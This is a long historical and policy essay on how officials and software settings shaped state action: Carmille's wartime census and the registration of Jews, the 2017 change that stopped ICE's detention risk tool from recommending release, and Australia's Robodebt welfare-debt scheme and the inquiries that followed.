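Carmille was an army comptroller who had trained as an artillery officer. After France's defeat in 1940, he built up a demographic service equipped with punch-card machines. The armistice had reduced the French army to a small force, and the service's hidden purpose was to keep a card for every man of fighting age so that a future government could call them up quickly. According to Lang's chronology of the wartime files, *Fichiers de population sous l'Occupation* (2018), the politician Marcel Déat exposed the service as cover for a recruitment file in a newspaper article on 25 December 1940. Carmille nevertheless stayed in charge for another three years.

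In 1941 Carmille's service ran a census of occupations, in which question 11 asked whether the respondent was of Jewish descent. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the American journalist Edwin Black argued that Carmille deliberately left the eleventh column unpunched so that the machines could not pick out Jews. Some later accounts call him an early hacker and claim that he reprogrammed the machines to skip the column.

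If this is true, it is an almost ideal case of covert resistance through configuration. One instruction to the punching rooms would have covered every card in the census. Visitors would have seen clerks hard at work, and nobody would have noticed the gap until someone asked for a table of Jews or tried to sort the cards by that column.

The main evidence for Black's account is that Carmille undoubtedly worked for the resistance and that his service was slow. The service had also taken on the figures from a separate count of Jews in June 1941, and it had not finished processing them when the Germans arrested Carmille in February 1944. But the delay may not have been deliberate, because many of the people in that count were born abroad or in Alsace, which Germany had annexed, and so had no identification number to match against the service's records.

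Seltzer and Anderson judge Carmille much more harshly. They name him among the heads of statistical agencies who used the political climate of the occupation to propose big new collections of data, exposing vulnerable people to further risk. He may have made such proposals as cover, because he wanted the data for the army, or because he liked large files. Whatever his motive, leaving a column unpunched kept the answers on the completed forms, and a more willing successor could have ordered clerks to go back and punch them.

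In 1998 the historians Jean-Pierre Azéma, Raymond Lévy-Bruhl and Béatrice Touchelay wrote a report for INSEE, the French statistical institute, on the wartime service it grew out of. They did not find that the police had used the service's files to round up Jews. This clears Carmille of the worst charge against him, but it also weakens the claim that he saved people by leaving the column blank, because if the police were not working from his cards, the blank column cannot have kept many people from being deported.

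The police had registered Jews in Paris in the autumn of 1940, and a police department kept the resulting card index up to date by hand. Tammes contrasts this index with the provincial records, which often lacked a person's sex, occupation or nationality. In July 1942 French police used the Paris index to arrest about 13,000 people in two days. So even if Black is right about column 11 and Carmille denied the government a second list, it already had a good one for Paris, where it made its largest round-up.

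Opinion in France is still divided. Lévy (2020), in *Justice pour René Carmille*, defends Carmille against both summary French condemnation and American fantasy. Broche (2020), in *Le contrôleur général Carmille, la statistique au service de la Résistance*, credits him with preparing for the army's revenge and protecting many French people. An unsigned online biography, *René Carmille*, adds that he used the death notices that reached his office to make identity cards in false names for resisters, German deserters and Jews. These cards would have saved people more directly than a blank column, because each one protected a particular person. Carmille died at Dachau on 25 January 1945. There is little doubt that he resisted, but nobody has proved that he left the column blank deliberately.

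### How much registration explains

The following figures come from Griffioen and Zeller's *The Netherlands*, an essay for the Anne Frank House. Other historians' numbers differ by a point or two.

| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | about 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | over 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | about 80,000 | 25% |

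The Netherlands had the best population register and the highest death rate, and for a long time many historians connected the two. J. C. H. Blom, whose work Croes reviews, thought the most important features of the efficient Dutch bureaucracy were its almost complete registration and its hard-to-forge identity card. Seltzer and Anderson also consider the register important. They argue that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and that the best explanation is that more of the refugees avoided registering. However, Croes found no difference in survival nationwide between Jews of German and Dutch nationality, and he reports that hardly anyone refused to register.

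Croes and Tammes tested the common explanations in a joint dissertation. They matched wartime lists of Jewish residents against a memorial book of the dead to calculate a survival rate for each of 306 Dutch municipalities. The rates varied widely. In Winschoten, in the north-east, 12 percent of 430 Jewish residents survived, while in Zeist, near Utrecht, 67 percent of 229 did. Every municipality had registered its Jews in the same way, so registration could not explain the differences. Survival rates were lower in places with more pro-German policemen and higher in places with more Catholics. The province of Zeeland had the highest survival rate in the country, and officials there had begun listing Jews in June 1940, before anyone ordered them to.

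These findings refute the idea that registration doomed a person, but they do not show that it made no difference. When every town has the same register, a comparison between towns cannot measure the register's effect, which could still have been to raise the death rate in all of them above that of places without one. Tammes treats the variation between Dutch towns as the stronger evidence against registration as a useful aid to the killers, but it is strong evidence only that other factors mattered too.

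His comparison between countries avoids this problem, because some places had no registration. He sorted 21 occupied or collaborating countries and areas into three groups: those that registered Jews before deporting or killing them, those that did so late or in part, and those that never did. The share killed tended to be higher where there was less registration, by about 11 percentage points from one group to the next, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. In Lithuania and Ukraine, the Germans killed nearly all the Jews without a general register. In Bulgaria, the authorities registered Jews, but the share killed was 18 percent.

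This shows that the killers did not need a register everywhere. In the east, killing squads shot people near their homes, in places where many Jews lived close together and local helpers pointed them out. In western Europe, the Germans wanted to take people from mixed neighbourhoods and put them on trains without causing unrest, and an address list was probably much more useful for that. Denmark is the only western country in the study without a registration, and more than 90 percent of its Jews survived. The missing list was only one cause, since somebody leaked the round-up plan and boats carried about 7,200 people to Sweden. Counting all 21 places together is weak evidence about the few where the Germans depended most on paperwork.

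The Germans behaved as though lists mattered. In Copenhagen they raided the Jewish community's offices for names in September 1943, shortly after its leaders had moved the records to public archives. In Athens the rabbi and the community's leaders refused to provide a list, and the German commander ordered Jews to register in person. In the Italian zone of France, SS men without lists stopped men in the street and deported those who were circumcised. Each time the Germans found a substitute, but it was usually slower, cruder or easier to notice, and people who noticed it had a reason to hide.

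Griffioen and Zeller put the secrecy of the Dutch deportations near the centre of their explanation. The German police controlled the operation in the Netherlands almost alone, and they used false assurances and temporary exemptions to take people away in stages. In Belgium, violent raids frightened the remaining Jews into hiding early, and they found organised help sooner than Dutch Jews did. The essay does not list registration among the main causes, although Tammes points out that Griffioen and Zeller's dissertation counted it as an important factor. Their explanation is partly compatible with the older one, because summoning people quietly by post required correct addresses.

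The Germans also relied much more on local police in France than in the Netherlands. Ordinary police arrested two out of every three people deported from France, compared with one in four in the Netherlands. This made the first round-ups in France larger. But from October 1942, after public protests by church leaders and private pressure from the United States, the Vichy government refused to continue large-scale arrests of Jews. Deportations stopped for long periods. Vichy's motives were opportunistic, and it had already handed over many people, most of them foreigners, but its refusal had an effect because the Germans lacked the men to make the arrests themselves. The refusal is much better documented than anything Carmille did with punch cards, and it probably protected far more people.

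On this evidence, the Dutch register and identity card probably made deportation quicker and hiding harder, though nobody has measured by how much. Comparisons between countries that registered their Jews and countries that did not do not test the effect of the identity card, which may have been a greater danger than the register to people in hiding. Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands went into hiding and that the police and bounty hunters caught at least 12,000 of them.

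### A few insiders and many copies

Lentz and Carmille each controlled a record that many other offices relied on, much as a system administrator does today. Their posts gave them the same power, but Lentz used his to make the registration faster and more accurate, while Carmille, if Black is right, used his to make a census useless for finding Jews. If Lentz had refused, the occupiers could have appointed somebody else, but they would have had trouble finding anyone who knew the registers as well.

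Copies limited what such a person, or an attacker from outside, could do to stop the system. By the summer of 1942 the addresses of Dutch Jews were in the municipal registers, the inspectorate's card index, the Zentralstelle's duplicate and the lists that town halls had prepared for the security police. The Jewish Council had begun another card file on German orders, according to Arolsen Archives. A single refusal can block a policy that needs many clearances, but saboteurs have to destroy every copy of a list. If they had an even chance of destroying each of these five files, independently of the others, they would destroy all five about 3 percent of the time.

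A copied list goes out of date, however. In 1942 the security police had to go back to the town halls for new addresses, which gave local clerks another chance to delay or make mistakes, although Tammes found that the mayors kept supplying the information. An official who keeps a record up to date therefore retains some power after others have copied it, as long as they need the updates, but a government that wants to act once and quickly may not need them.

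After the war the new Dutch government tried to get rid of the registration of Jews. It destroyed the central material, and in April 1946 it told municipalities to send in all population cards marked with a J so that they could be destroyed. But many town halls had kept copies of the lists they typed for the Germans, and sixty years later Croes and Tammes used them to work out who had survived.

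## United States, 2013–2020: changing the settings of an immigration detention tool

Jacobus Lentz had to send instructions to more than a thousand town halls and chase those that were late. A modern agency can reach all its offices at once by changing a setting in the software they share. On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, made such a change to its Risk Classification Assessment, a computer program that advised officers on whom to detain. The program stopped recommending that anyone be released. Officers and supervisors kept the legal power to release people, but they used it about half as often as before.

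### From an arrest to a recommendation

The law requires ICE to detain some immigrants, including people with certain criminal convictions. ICE may detain others while their cases are pending or release them, with or without a bond, and its regulations call for a separate decision about each person. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, introduced the program nationally in January 2013. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Punishing with Impunity* that the department intended to reduce detention by basing it on the risk that a person would flee or endanger others.

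*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (2020), an earlier report by Koulish and Evans, explains how the program worked. ICE had to make a first decision within 48 hours of taking someone into custody. An officer recorded any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and checked whether the law made detention mandatory. The program then scored the person's danger to the public, mostly from the number, severity and dates of offences in an FBI database. It scored flight risk mainly from an interview about matters such as family, work permits, length of residence and whether the person had a lawyer.

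The program rated each score low, medium or high and combined the two ratings into one of four outputs: release, detention with the option of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. An officer who disagreed with a recommendation had to give reasons. A supervisor then made the final decision.

ICE could change the result by altering the points for each factor, the severity assigned to each offence, the thresholds between ratings or the recommendation attached to each pair of ratings. At first, two traffic offences within five years gave a person a medium rating for danger to the public. In February 2015 ICE moved most traffic offences into a new category that did not count, so someone with the same record could get a low rating.

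### Officers who wanted more detention

Many ICE officers thought the program too lenient. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied 1.4 million assessments that ICE made with 19 versions of the program between 2012 and 2016. They measured how often staff disagreed with it, which is close to what other researchers call the override rate, the share of automated recommendations that human reviewers change.

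Under a version in use after the 2012 election, officers disagreed with the tool in 33 percent of cases it rated low danger and 18 percent of cases it rated high danger. Under the version in use before the 2016 election, disagreement had fallen to 20 percent of low-danger cases and 2 percent of high-danger cases.

Koulish and Calvo used the term "punitive bias" for the part of this gap that their statistical model could not explain, which was about 5 percentage points under the earlier version of the tool and 10 under the later one. The term is too strong, because the model accounted for caseloads, flight risk and the election calendar but not the details in each file, which may have given officers good reasons to disagree. Those details are unlikely to explain the sudden rise in disagreement after the officers' union announced its endorsement of Donald Trump for president on Monday 26 September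 2016. Officers disagreed with 26 percent of low danger ratings over the surrounding six weeks, but with 44 percent on the day after the announcement and 53 percent the day after that.

ICE responded to disagreement with the program's recommendations by changing the program. In January 2014, headquarters announced in a memo that criminal records would count for more, so that supervisors would need to override the recommendations less often. Evans and Koulish (2020) found in *Manipulating Risk* that headquarters had already weakened the program at its launch by telling supervisors they could override it to follow local detention policy. Implementation slack worked against leniency in this case, because officers and supervisors used their discretion to resist a reform from above, and headquarters gave way.

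### The changes of 2015 and 2017

In November 2014, President Obama told ICE to concentrate on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. ICE wrote these priorities into the program the following February. People who had entered illegally since the start of 2014 could no longer get a low flight-risk rating, no matter how strong their family ties were. The program also stopped recommending bond for anyone, but it still recommended release for people with low ratings on both measures.

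In February 2017, soon after President Trump took office, his homeland security secretary, John Kelly, issued two memos telling officers to treat all immigration violations alike, regardless of criminal history or risk. Supervisors in New York then began to reject the tool's recommendations more often. Koulish and Evans found that the supervisors' override rate for people with a low danger rating rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May. In June ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, and the override rate quickly fell. A low override rate can therefore result from an agency changing its software to match its staff's decisions.

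### What happened in New York

The figures most often associated with this change come from a lawsuit against ICE's New York office. Hausman (2020) analysed 20,433 of the office's decisions for the plaintiffs in *Declaration of David Hausman*. Up to 5 June 2017, ICE released 348 of the 874 people rated low for both danger and flight risk, and offered bond to 61 (47 percent combined). From then until September 2019, it released 9 of 322 such people and offered bond to 3 (3.7 percent combined). Release alone fell from 40 percent to 3 percent, so comparing 47 percent with 3 percent mixes a measure that includes bond offers with one that doesn't.

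Hausman's totals and yearly figures together make it possible to divide 2017 at the date of the change.

| Period | People with two low ratings | Program recommended release | ICE released or offered bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 (37%) | 85 (56%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 (71%) | 215 (65%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 (64%) | 30 (24%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January–5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 32 (21%) |
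| 6 June–31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 4 (4%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |
| January–September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 3 (4%) |

In 2013 the New York office released or offered bond to at least 29 people whom the program had recommended detaining. In the first five months of 2017 it detained without bond at least 116 of the 148 people whom the program had recommended releasing. The office was already holding most low-risk people before ICE removed the release recommendation.

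Even after the change, the program seldom recommended detention for this group in New York. In 2018 it referred 144 of the 163 people to a supervisor, and supervisors detained at least 139 of those 144. The supervisors could have released them without contradicting the software, so the new setting alone cannot explain why they almost never did.

Among everyone the New York office dealt with, the share released or offered bond had its largest fall earlier, from 40 percent in 2014 to 8 percent in 2015, when the program stopped recommending bond. By then, however, ICE was following new arrest priorities and the number of cases had halved, so the office was probably seeing a different mix of people.

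### Separating the software from the orders

In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) tried to isolate the software's effect by comparing decisions made just before and just after 5 June 2017. Kelly's memos had been in force for more than three months by then, and the mix of people ICE arrested was unlikely to change overnight, so a sudden drop in releases at that date would probably come from the new version of the program.

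He found that the share of people whom ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 to around 5 percent. The new version recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, partly because ICE had also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds. Officers rejected these recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers' decisions to release someone.

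This is better evidence than the New York totals, which combine the effects of everything that changed over several years. But Hausman could not separate the effect of removing the release recommendation from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. His method also cannot rule out the effect of an unpublished instruction issued with the new version. On his evidence, one change of settings immediately did much of what would otherwise have required new orders to officers across the country.

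A change that favoured release might have achieved much less. Before June 2017 officers rejected well over half of the program's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Human reviewers often defer to software, but these officers did so mainly when it favoured detention. Hausman knew of no criminal court where judges so rarely overrode recommendations to detain, and he suggested that ICE officers might behave differently because they lack a judge's independence. The new setting suited the agency's leaders and many of its officers, whereas the original program had recommended more leniency than officers wanted.

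The change also affected which officers had to explain their decisions, because they had to give reasons for departing from the program's recommendation. An officer who wanted to release someone despite a recommendation to detain had to convince a supervisor as well.

### Who could have blocked it

Koulish and Evans report that an email sent on behalf of Marc Rapp, an assistant director in charge of law enforcement systems, announced the 2015 changes to ICE's field office directors and their deputies. They trace the 2017 change to Kelly's memos but do not identify who ordered it. Somebody had to prepare the new version and put it into use, and that person could have refused or delayed. Any delay would probably have been short, because ICE could have given the job to someone else, and anyone waiting for the new version would have noticed that it had not arrived.

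Officers could still argue for releasing individual immigrants, but only on the record, and covert resistance had become harder. In 2013 a sympathetic officer could have lowered an immigrant's flight score by describing the person's family ties generously. After February 2015 those ties hardly counted, and after June 2017 no set of answers could produce a recommendation to release. Supervisors had more power because they made the final decision, but each could protect only the people whose cases she reviewed.

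Changing the program also let ICE avoid a clearance point outside the agency. To adopt a general no-release policy lawfully, ICE would at least have had to publish a proposed rule and invite public comment, so immigrants' lawyers would have known about the policy before it took effect.

### How outsiders found out

The department kept the program's results from detained immigrants, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed ICE's decisions. In 2014 Evans, Koulish and three colleagues requested the scoring method under the freedom of information law. The department replied that it had no such records, although it had described the program to Congress. The researchers sued, and the two sides settled on 19 January 2017, the day before Trump took office, so that new government lawyers could not reopen the talks. The department eventually released the scoring rules, but nothing showing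 why it had chosen the factors in them or how well those factors predicted flight or danger.

In 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had removed the release recommendation. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) had to sue to get ICE's New York data, according to its case page, *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The software had made it easy to change the policy quietly, but it also kept the records that exposed the change. For each case, the released spreadsheets gave the two risk ratings, the recommendation, the final decision and the date. Without those ratings, ICE could more easily have argued that it was detaining more people because it was arresting more dangerous ones.

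### Velesaca v. Decker

NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a group of public defenders, filed the lawsuit on 28 February 2020. They argued that ICE's New York office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, which broke the rule that it must consider each person separately. They said people who should have gone home were waiting weeks or months in jail to see an immigration judge. According to the complaint, judges granted bond to about 40 percent of people whose requests they heard.

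ICE denied that any such policy existed. A senior official in the New York office swore that officers considered each case and pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with convictions or pending charges. Reviewing each case individually would not always have led to release. Jose Velesaca, the first named plaintiff, had two drunk-driving convictions, and an immigration judge had refused him bond because of that history.

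In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, federal judge Alvin Hellerstein (2020) answered that ICE had not claimed that the share of people with criminal records changed markedly around 2017. He wrote that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, even though nobody had produced a written order. He did not need to decide how much of the policy was due to the software.

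Hellerstein issued a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020, about a month after the plaintiffs sued but nearly three years after ICE changed the program. By September 2019, the New York office had made about 6,900 detention decisions under the new settings. The injunction barred the office from applying stricter release practices than those it had used before 6 June 2017. The program had stopped recommending bond more than two years before that date. The injunction did not cover other field offices or require ICE to restore the old settings.

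Within weeks the two sides were arguing over how ICE should carry out the injunction. They settled in 2022, and ICE agreed to give everyone covered by the settlement a fair chance at release or bond. In March 2025, almost eight years after ICE removed the release recommendation, the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court. They said ICE's own data showed that the no-release policy was still in operation, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. A judge again ruled against the agency.

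## Australia, 2015–2019: welfare debt notices without a human check

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, known as Robodebt, that calculated welfare debts by treating a person's yearly earnings as if they had arrived in equal amounts every fortnight. In 2016 it began demanding money from welfare recipients based on these calculations, usually without an official checking them. ICE's program, by contrast, only advised a supervisor, who decided whether to detain each person. Robodebt raised hundreds of thousands of debts that had no basis in law, and government lawyers had doubted the method before the scheme began. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later spent ten months finding out who had objected and what had happened to their objections.

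### How averaging created debts

The Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink. Recipients who worked reported their earnings each fortnight, and the department reduced their benefit if they earned above a set amount. The Social Security Act 1991 required the department to use what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that help arrived when the person needed it. Employers, however, gave the tax office only a total for each worker, often for the whole financial year.

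The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how the department used these totals. A computer compared the employer's total with the earnings the recipient had declared. When the two differed, the department told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not reply, could not supply better information, or confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Where the average was more than a person could earn on full benefit, the system recorded an overpayment, and the department added a 10 percent penalty.

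Suppose a benefit pays 500 Australian dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A woman works from July to December for $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for 13 fortnights and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned $26,000 and gives the whole financial year as her period of work.

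The system divides $26,000 by 26 and gets $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. On $1,000 her benefit would have been only $50, so she appears to have been overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights. The system calculates a debt of $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty, although she owes nothing. If the employer had given the right dates, the system would have assigned all her earnings to the months she worked and found no debt. Averaging is also accurate for someone who earns the same wage all year, but many people who need income support have irregular work.

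### The checks that disappeared

Human Services had compared its records with tax data for years, but it had treated a mismatch only as a reason to review a file. Each year compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply the person's pay details. The Australian Public Service Commission's report on the officials involved, *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), notes that Centrelink could also use its legal powers to get payslips or bank statements on the recipient's behalf. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often after the person had agreed that the result was right.

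Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves for work they had done as much as five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some of the employers had since closed. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The employees who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to use the website, and managers told compliance officers to send people there too.

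In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people contacted the department. Many of the others had probably never seen the letter, because the department used old addresses for people who had left welfare years before. It went ahead anyway, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of files officers had once reviewed in a year. Not every notice led to a debt, but by 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

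Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Nicole Hibberd-Smith, a mother of three who had gone on benefits in 2016 after her husband died suddenly, received a letter demanding $3,000. She said in SBS's Russian-language report on the Royal Commission that she had tried to reach a legal centre, given up because of the waiting list, and borrowed money to pay. By January 2017 newspapers were publishing many similar stories, and one reported the suicide of a young man.

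### The 2014 advice and the Cabinet proposal

A separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law, and its staff objected almost as soon as they heard of the plan. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) collects these warnings. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, wrote that he could not support the proposal because averaging "does not accord with legislation". The department's own lawyers gave similar advice at about the same time. In January 2015 a branch manager, Murray Kimber, said the plan would require a change in the law, and an acting group manager, Andrew Whitecross, told Human Services that his department did not support it. Inside Human Services, Tenille Collins, an assistant director, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers or outside groups. Her director agreed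 but felt he had no time.

All of these people objected openly, and at first their objections worked. On 12 February 2015 Human Services acknowledged in a brief to ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed the brief on 20 February and told the departments to work on the changes needed. Within eleven days the departments had drafted a Cabinet proposal that said no legislation was required. The draft did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the government would keep assessing income in the same way. Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the proposal on 25 March, along with others from the 51 that the social services portfolio had put forward for the budget.

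The Royal Commission found it impossible to believe that any official closely involved honestly thought averaging had been removed from the plan, because the proposal still included 866,857 reviews and savings of $1.1 billion, only slightly less than the $1.2 billion in the February brief. These officials had a reason to avoid the subject, because making averaging legal would have required the government to ask Parliament to change the benefit rules retrospectively, years after people had been paid.

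The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers while the two departments were preparing the proposal. Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, told the Royal Commission that she "did not notice" the change, according to The New Daily's *Top bureaucrat Kathryn Campbell ‘did not notice’ major robodebt change* (2023). InDaily's *Senior bureaucrat’s ‘lack of curiosity’ over robodebt legality* (2022) reported that she had earlier admitted to a "lack of curiosity" about the need for legislation. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected this as untrue.

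Cabinet was a clearance point, like the agencies in Oakland that had to agree to the hangar. But ministers could refuse only what the document described, so one false statement in the draft disabled every later check that relied on it. Human Services shaped the decision through its draft without using AI, but *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a similar danger in governments that use AI to select records and draft decisions. The leader keeps the formal sign-off, but whoever controls the drafting has already made most of the decision.

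### Taylor and the tax office

Early in 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, wrote to her supervisor and to an internal help desk that the department was asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she called fraud. Staff were still handling the cases themselves because the online system did not open until July. Their instructions were to rely on the tax figures when a recipient did not answer, and Taylor's messages did not change them.

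In February 2017 Taylor wrote directly to Campbell because she feared that others were misleading the secretary about how much the method had changed. That failed as well, and she retired in mid-2017. According to The Canberra Times, she believed the government was stealing from vulnerable people.

The Australian Public Service Commission found that other junior staff had also identified the risks correctly and that senior managers had not always acted on their warnings. Several officials described workplaces where people regarded criticism as an obstacle to delivery. Email was also part of the problem. One senior official received an average of 4,000 emails a month, and junior staff often forwarded important messages without saying they were important. When they got no reply, they assumed that their manager knew about the problem and had approved.

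The tax office had far more power over the scheme than compliance officers such as Taylor, because every averaged debt depended on its data. It wrote to Human Services about its concerns in December 2016. In July 2017 one of its directors, Tyson Fawcett, asked for an urgent discussion of how the department was using the data. Failing that, he asked it to "cease and desist" until it could give an assurance. InDaily's *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (2022) reported that Human Services insisted on continuing, and the scheme continued to use tax data for another two years. Withholding new data could have seriously damaged the scheme, but Fawcett only asked the department to stop.

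### How officials satisfied the Ombudsman

In January 2017, after weeks of bad press, Human Services paused the online system to make improvements. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began an inquiry that covered the scheme's legality. Social Services now needed a legal opinion that supported averaging, and one of its own lawyers advised that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" when a recipient gave no information. The advice cited no statute or court case, and the Royal Commission found that pressure on the lawyer had influenced it.

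Social Services gave the Ombudsman the new advice but not the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 advice and said that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the tax figures, and that this had removed the need for legislation. But the plan had always allowed corrections.

Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had emailed concerns about averaging in January 2015. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that in 2017 she intentionally misled the Ombudsman. She had risked little by objecting early, because the scheme was then only a proposal from another department. By 2017, an honest answer would have meant admitting that her own department had let an unlawful scheme go ahead.

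The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and Human Services resumed its work. Ministers and officials then cited the report against journalists, academics and a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. The investigation did more harm than having no investigation, because it gave the scheme an independent endorsement. The Ombudsman raised the legality of averaging again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

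### Tribunal decisions, one debt at a time

A recipient could challenge a debt before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions. Few people did, partly because the notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount. But tribunal members set aside some of the debts, finding that an average could not prove what someone had earned.

Human Services disagreed with these decisions but did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which might have ruled on the whole method. It followed the tribunal's directions in each case, usually by looking for other evidence, and went on averaging everybody else's income. Under an agreement between the departments, it should have referred the decisions to Social Services, whose secretary had a legal duty to take account of them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other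 recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. By not appealing, Human Services ensured that each member who ruled against averaging protected only one person, like a caseworker who refuses to process one file.

The legal warnings nevertheless accumulated. In July 2017 a barrister, Peter Hanks, told a conference that averaging was unlawful, and a Human Services lawyer in the audience sent Campbell a summary. In mid-2018 Human Services finally referred a tribunal decision to Social Services. The decision relied on an article by Professor Carney, a former tribunal member whose term the government had not renewed, as Shorten pointed out. Social Services asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice, and in August the firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. Social Services never requested a final version or acted on the draft, and the scheme ran for another fifteen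 months.

### How it ended, and what it cost

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a debt in the first case, *Masterton*. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, its usual response, hoping to end the case. It also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, who advised in September that averaged tax data alone could not show that a person owed anything.

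The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough to satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The announcement came five years after Mason's email, whereas US judges began to act on cancelled student records within weeks in 2025. The government gave way before a contested ruling because its own lawyer had told it that it was wrong.

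In 2020 the government agreed to repay $746 million to about 381,000 people. It also wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. That November, it settled a class action on the day the trial was due to start. According to SBS, it paid $112 million in compensation, of which Hibberd-Smith received nothing. Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript 20 March 2026* (2026) put the total cost of redress and compensation at about $2.4 billion. The government had expected the whole package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years.

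Estimates of how many people the scheme harmed vary. Shorten spoke of 433,000 people in TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* referred to more than 500,000 victims. The number of refunds is lower than both figures because many people had never paid the money the government demanded.

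The officials responsible faced few penalties. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 of the 16 people it examined had broken the civil service code of conduct, a total of 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches, including creating a culture that kept staff from raising problems, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Only current employees could be sanctioned, and four received reprimands, fines or demotions. Some of those who had left might have been dismissed if they had still been employed.

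In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Campbell and Morrison. It did not send either finding to prosecutors, because the key admissions could not have been used in a criminal court. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticised the NACC for questioning witnesses in private and believing too much of what they said.

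### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Before the system was automated, compliance officers prevented false debts by doing their ordinary work. An officer who rang the employer of the woman in the example would have learned that she had left in December, and did not need to disagree with the policy or take any risk to do so. Once the system raised debts from files that no officer had opened, staff lost both this routine check and the chance to resist covertly by closing a doubtful case. An inquiry report quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), a legal blog, used the case of a person with a brain injury to show that staff could not override automated processes. The case is one client's experience, as told by a welfare rights group, but it is consistent with what the Royal Commission found about the system's design.

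The scale of the scheme also depended on automation. At 20,000 files a year, compliance officers would have needed 43 years to complete the 866,857 reviews in the Cabinet proposal. The government could have hired more officers, but their wages would have used up much of the savings.

Taylor's first complaint fits this explanation less well. She was working on cases by hand in early 2016, and an instruction from her own department prevented her from clearing people. Later the online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, but averaging continued. Putting people back into the process did not help recipients while those people had to follow the same rule.

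The evidence is stronger that officials who could have stopped the scheme did not. Human Services switched the online system off in January 2017 and back on after the Ombudsman's report, so its leaders could have left it off. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. Ministers could also have stopped it. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Shorten read out a finding that one of them, Christian Porter, should at least have told his department to show him its legal advice. Another, Stuart Robert, had publicly defended the debts with figures he knew could not be right.

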